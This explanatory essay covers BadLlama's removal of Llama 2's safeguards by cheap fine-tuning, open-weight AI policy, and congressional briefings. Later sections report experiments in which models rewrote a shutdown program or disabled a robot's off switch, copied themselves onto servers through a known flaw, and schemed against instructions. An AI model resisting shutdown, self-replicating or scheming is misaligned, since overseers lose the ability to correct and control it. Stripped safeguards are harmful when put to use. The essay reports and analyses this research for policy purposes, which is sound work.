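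California came closer to writing the BadLlama argument into law. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from their models, including versions that other people had altered. Responsibility would have passed to the person altering the model only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, so the original developer would have remained responsible for a modification as cheap as BadLlama.

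Opponents including Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said this would discourage open release, since no developer can control what strangers do with its weights. Critics also objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and legislators narrowed it to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. A narrower 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

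The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must test them and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × weights × tokens. For the largest Llama 2 model this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²³, about a twelfth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Neither law would have covered Llama 2, but both were aimed at the more capable models that the BadLlama team was worried about.

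American federal policy took the opposite approach. An executive order in June 2026 gave the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. The framework does not apply to open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua reported that developers submit their models voluntarily, and that the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities jump. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

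The exemption reverses the priority that follows from BadLlama, because the government tests models that a company can still correct or switch off and skips those that nobody can recall. A practical defence is that open-weight models still trailed the best American closed models in August 2026, as Dahlkamp and colleagues reported, so testing the closed ones first covers the most dangerous abilities. But a capability threshold would achieve that without exempting open models as a class, since it would leave out weak open models and require strong ones to be tested before release.

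Industry has lobbied against going further. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies warned in an open letter that "premature restrictions" would harm competition and drive users to Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in December and emphasised lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

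The Chinese models are a good reason not to restrict an American model that is no more capable, because attackers could download a Chinese one instead. They are a much weaker reason to publish a model well ahead of anything already available.

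## How did Ladish take the result to policymakers, and what came of it?

Ladish and his contacts showed BadLlama to people in Congress and the White House, many of whom had not known that a model's safeguards could be removed so easily. Tristan Harris, a campaigner for technology regulation, also presented the finding to most of the US Senate in September 2023, before the paper was published. The finding got attention, but there is no available account of it changing a law or rule.

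### The briefings

Ladish guessed that most AI researchers understood that anyone with a model's weights could remove its safeguards, but that most policymakers and most of the public did not. In his April 2024 AXRP conversation with Filan, he said he was still surprised when this turned out to be true. People reacted with "Wait, what? You can just remove the guardrails?" and found it scary that it cost so little. Ladish thought it was reasonable for them not to know, but said he kept assuming, at gut level, that other people knew what his friends knew.

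Ladish showed the result to some policymakers himself, and he told Filan that friends of the team had talked to people in Congress, including the Senate, and in the White House. He said reactions varied. Many congressional staffers were technically able and already knew what it showed, and Ladish valued them because they could take the work to colleagues who didn't. He gave no names, dates or number of meetings, and no other account of them has surfaced.

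Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by a co-founder of Facebook, was then paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article warned that the network was pushing AI catastrophe to the top of the agenda, perhaps at the expense of other concerns. Ladish didn't say whether he or his friends met any of these fellows. If they did, the fellows' interest would be weak evidence of interest across Congress.

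### The Senate forum

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine closed meetings on AI. He wanted to pass bipartisan legislation within a year, according to Fortune (2023). *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 22 guests and more than 65 senators, who could not ask questions. The guests included Zuckerberg and Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology who was best known for criticising social media.

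Harris told those at the meeting that his team had removed the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find those instructions on the internet. The Washington Post attributed this account to two anonymous people familiar with the meeting, in a report that the Press Herald reprinted.

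Ladish told Filan that Harris had "mentioned the work", so he evidently thought Harris was describing BadLlama. But the details don't match. The BadLlama paper put the cost at under $200, and Harris credited his own team. The forum was also seven weeks before that paper and four weeks before *unRLHF*, so Harris could not have been quoting either. He might have meant an early version of the experiment, the total cost of several attempts, or a separate test by other engineers, but none of the accounts settles this.

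Harris's point about safeguards was much stronger than his point about weapons. Ladish's team and others later published good evidence that fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, but nobody has shown that the instructions Harris described would have worked. His choice of a biological weapon as the example made it easy for Zuckerberg to reply, "It's on the internet." That is a reasonable answer to a claim about dangerous information, but it does not address the claim that Meta's safeguards can be removed.

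Zuckerberg had defended those safeguards in his opening statement. The prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (Zuckerberg, 2023), lists fine-tuning and the filters that cloud companies add to the systems "most people will actually use", though an attacker would leave those filters out. He also argued that open release spreads opportunity, lets more people find flaws, and keeps the technical standard American, noting that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi.

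Zuckerberg and Ladish disagreed less than the exchange with Harris suggests. Ladish accepted that people could already get the information online: "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?" Zuckerberg said Meta would reconsider open release if AI systems got close to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people. But he did not say how anyone would recognise that point, and he left the decision to Meta. Harris objected to this, saying in a statement that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that open release was fine for some models but might not be for some future ones, and that developers would need to evaluate them as they went. His position was close to the BadLlama team's later call for testing before release.

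Accounts of the exchange also differ. Two senators who were there told a reporter the following week that the weapon was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had said guides to making it were on YouTube, which Harris disputed. One of the senators called it one of the few moments that got people's attention, but said the meeting then moved straight on to the next speaker.

A version published six months later in Politico's *US and EU don't agree on AI rules. Will China step in* (2024) was worse for Harris. According to a summary in Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search, people laughed, and an anonymous official said that it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Politico had interviewed more than three dozen people and granted many of them anonymity, so readers cannot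 tell how close this official was to the exchange. The accounts disagree on whether Zuckerberg looked the information up or only said that it was there, but in all of them his answer worked well enough at the time.

### From a working example to a forecast

Future AI systems are hard to demonstrate because they don't exist yet, so Ladish started with something people could see. He told Filan that people get lost in abstract arguments about superintelligence. Someone who has watched an AI system deceive a person, and knows what it did well and badly, can ask what would happen if it became ten times better.

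Ladish described a method in which Palisade would build the most capable system it could from current models, then run the previous generation on the same task to show how fast the models were improving. It would next say what the systems could not do, and only after that argue about where the trend was heading, including which further abilities an AI system would need before it could take power from people. Harris's account, at least as reported, included the frightening example but did not compare Llama 2 with an earlier model or describe its limits.

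One early demonstration used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. A MATS scholar working with Ladish built a system that hired one worker to deliver balloons to an address and another to deliver greeting cards. Ladish then wanted to try tasks closer to dangerous ones, such as getting a worker to deliver a flash drive without knowing that it held malicious software. He thought that with five engineers and six months, he could make a system that got TaskRabbit workers to build a bomb. But he did not think this would add any important risk, because anyone who could hire five engineers could have them build a better bomb directly.

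Filan asked whether demonstrations taught people much that they wouldn't learn from using a chatbot. "At some level, no," Ladish said, and he encouraged people to try the models themselves. But he thought models could do much more with scaffolding, the software that gives a model instructions and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a voice-cloning program. He also expected later models to need less scaffolding. The TaskRabbit system already filled in web pages with a general-purpose tool running on GPT-4, so the team hadn't had to write code for each form. He guessed the older GPT-3.5 would do much worse, but had not tested it.

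A demonstration can prove that something is possible without showing how often it happens, because the audience normally sees an attempt that worked. The comparison between generations can also mislead, because if the newer model has better scaffolding, the audience can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model. Ladish recognised that tests of this kind measure a model and its scaffolding together. Even a fair comparison of two generations is weak evidence of how long the trend will last.

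Still, at least one of Palisade's forecasts has held up. In The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Ladish recalled in 2026 that about a year and a half earlier his team had told congressional and administration staff that AI agents able to hack largely on their own were coming, though none existed yet. The team expected them because training had changed. OpenAI had trained its o1 model by trial and error on programming problems, as well as on text written by people, and performance was rising fast. By the time of the interview, Anthropic's Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws, and the break-ins at other companies came to light later that summer.

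This is one forecast, and Ladish was describing it afterwards. But it supports his method better than the Senate exchange does, because the team gave a reason for expecting a particular ability, and the forecast could have turned out wrong.

### Shutdown and self-replication

Palisade's later demonstrations have been more about losing control of AI systems than about people misusing them. In its best-known experiment, researchers gave language models tasks and set up a program to shut them down before they finished. Some models rewrote the program so that they could carry on. Ladish expected to find cases like this, but he was surprised that OpenAI's o3 and an early version of its Codex model sometimes rewrote the program even when the researchers had instructed them to allow the shutdown and to put this above everything else.

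Palisade then tested the same idea with a language model controlling a small robot dog near a red button marked as the dog's off switch. In some runs the model altered the code so the button wouldn't work. Ladish said the robot made the result more visceral but added little else. He also said nobody was about to lose control of these models, since OpenAI could simply shut them down.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, examined the original experiment and found it much less alarming. His team considered whether the models wanted to survive or were confused about which of their conflicting instructions to put first. They tested the second explanation by writing clearer instructions. If confusion explains the behaviour, the experiment mostly shows that the prompts were badly worded.

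Ladish replied that this left out the explanation Palisade thought most likely, a strong drive to complete tasks. When Palisade ran the exact instructions Nanda's team had written, some models still sometimes prevented shutdown. He accepted that ambiguity was part of the cause and that the models probably weren't afraid of dying. He admitted that Palisade was partly to blame for the confusion because it had announced the result on Twitter before publishing a full write-up.

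If the models understood the clearer instructions, his reply is a good one, because it shows that wording was not the whole problem. But the dispute also shows a risk of using such experiments to brief people. A robot that disables its own off switch looks like an animal trying to stay alive, which Ladish thinks is the wrong reading. A policymaker could remember the robot but misunderstand why it disabled the switch.

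In a more recent demonstration, Palisade showed that open-weight models could copy themselves from one computer to another. A model broke into a server through a known security flaw, set up a copy of itself there, and instructed the copy to do the same. Unlike Mythos, these models could not find new flaws, so the demonstration depended on unprotected machines. Still, it came close to the autonomous replication that the 70B paper named as a future danger in 2023.

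### What Ladish asked governments to do

In 2024 Ladish's main request was for red lines, limits agreed in advance beyond which a government would require developers to work differently. He summed up the existing approach as "we'll keep an eye on it. And you can't do crimes." He wanted governments to gather leading researchers, including those who disagreed with him, to work out where the limits should be. As one example, he thought developers would already have gone too far by the time an AI system could design a successor more than twice as good without human help.

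He also wanted the leading developers to work in very secure conditions, report closely to the government, and have some way to stop in an emergency. He wanted tests of how well researchers understood a model, alongside the usual tests of what it could do. A model might behave well in every test while planning something else, and he thought better understanding was the main way to catch this. The researchers he asked said their tools weren't good enough even to define what full understanding would mean. He suggested starting with a crude list of questions that anyone who understood a model should be able to answer.

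By 2026 Ladish was asking for an international agreement to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. He had earlier given essentially this example of a red line, and he now had a plan for enforcing it. The United States and China would each know where the other's advanced chips were and roughly what they were being used for. Companies could still make useful products and search for new medicines. He told The Cognitive Revolution that humanity might be ready for recursive self-improvement in five or ten years, but that going ahead now was "pretty insane". He thought the monitoring was technically feasible and that the politics and messaging would be harder.

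BadLlama supports only a small part of this programme, the part about testing before release. The case for a pause depends on separate claims about how soon AI could take over its own development and whether people could still control it.

### How much do briefings achieve?

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has given a more detailed account of similar work. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. They came from several parties, both houses at Westminster, and the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

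Her experience supports Ladish's guess about what politicians know. She estimated that 80% to 85% of those she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" But she met few well-informed staffers like those Ladish found in Congress. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

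She also found that concrete examples helped, especially in explaining how people might lose control of AI. She used an experiment by Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, in which models schemed against their instructions, and recommended a video of it that runs under two minutes. She joked that a robot doing a backflip gave people a better feel for what was coming than any polished pitch. She advised that politicians need something they can repeat in their own words, which also suits BadLlama because it can be explained in one sentence.

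But demonstrations were a secondary part of her approach. She got further by showing people a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and letting them read the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed it. She thought that, as a campaigner, she lacked the authority to make the case alone. She did not compare meetings with and without a demonstration, so it is unclear from her account how much the demonstrations added.

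Her most useful advice is to judge a meeting by what the parliamentarian does afterwards, such as arranging introductions, sponsoring events or supporting the campaign in public, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. About one in three of those she met publicly backed a statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most advanced systems need regulation. This is good evidence that briefings can get politicians to take a position, although the figure comes from the campaign itself, and those who accepted a meeting may have been easier to persuade than those who didn't.

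Ladish has less to show by this standard. The surprise he described is good evidence that people hadn't known the safeguards could be removed, but not that they agreed with him about what to do. Harris raised the same finding in front of most of the Senate, which is a stronger sign that someone outside the team thought it mattered. Ladish did not report that anyone had introduced a bill or changed their position because of the finding.

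Miller recorded that the forum produced no commitments from the companies. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, but they disagreed about how. The following month, the four senators who ran the forums announced a bill covering rewards for finding security flaws, reports on data sharing and financial regulation, and military uses of AI. As Miller describes it, the bill did not restrict open weights.

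Open models came up again at later forums, including the second, seventh and eighth, but not only as a danger. At the second, participants weighed national security against the chance for American innovation. At the eighth, Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that competition in the open-source community could be "a powerful tool" for improving AI safety, if leading developers changed how they built their models.

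The federal policy that most closely matches BadLlama is President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023, the day before the paper appeared. The order named the removal of safeguards as a risk of publishing weights and called for the report that NTIA later wrote. Ladish's friends showed the work to people in the White House, so it might have had some influence on the order. But he didn't say when they did, other researchers were making the same point, and no source connects the work to the order. Neither NTIA's advice nor the White House's 2026 testing framework led to limits on open weights.

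The companies did not come to agree either. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg still argued that a few gatekeepers controlling AI was the greater danger, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried more about powerful abilities spreading beyond anyone's control.
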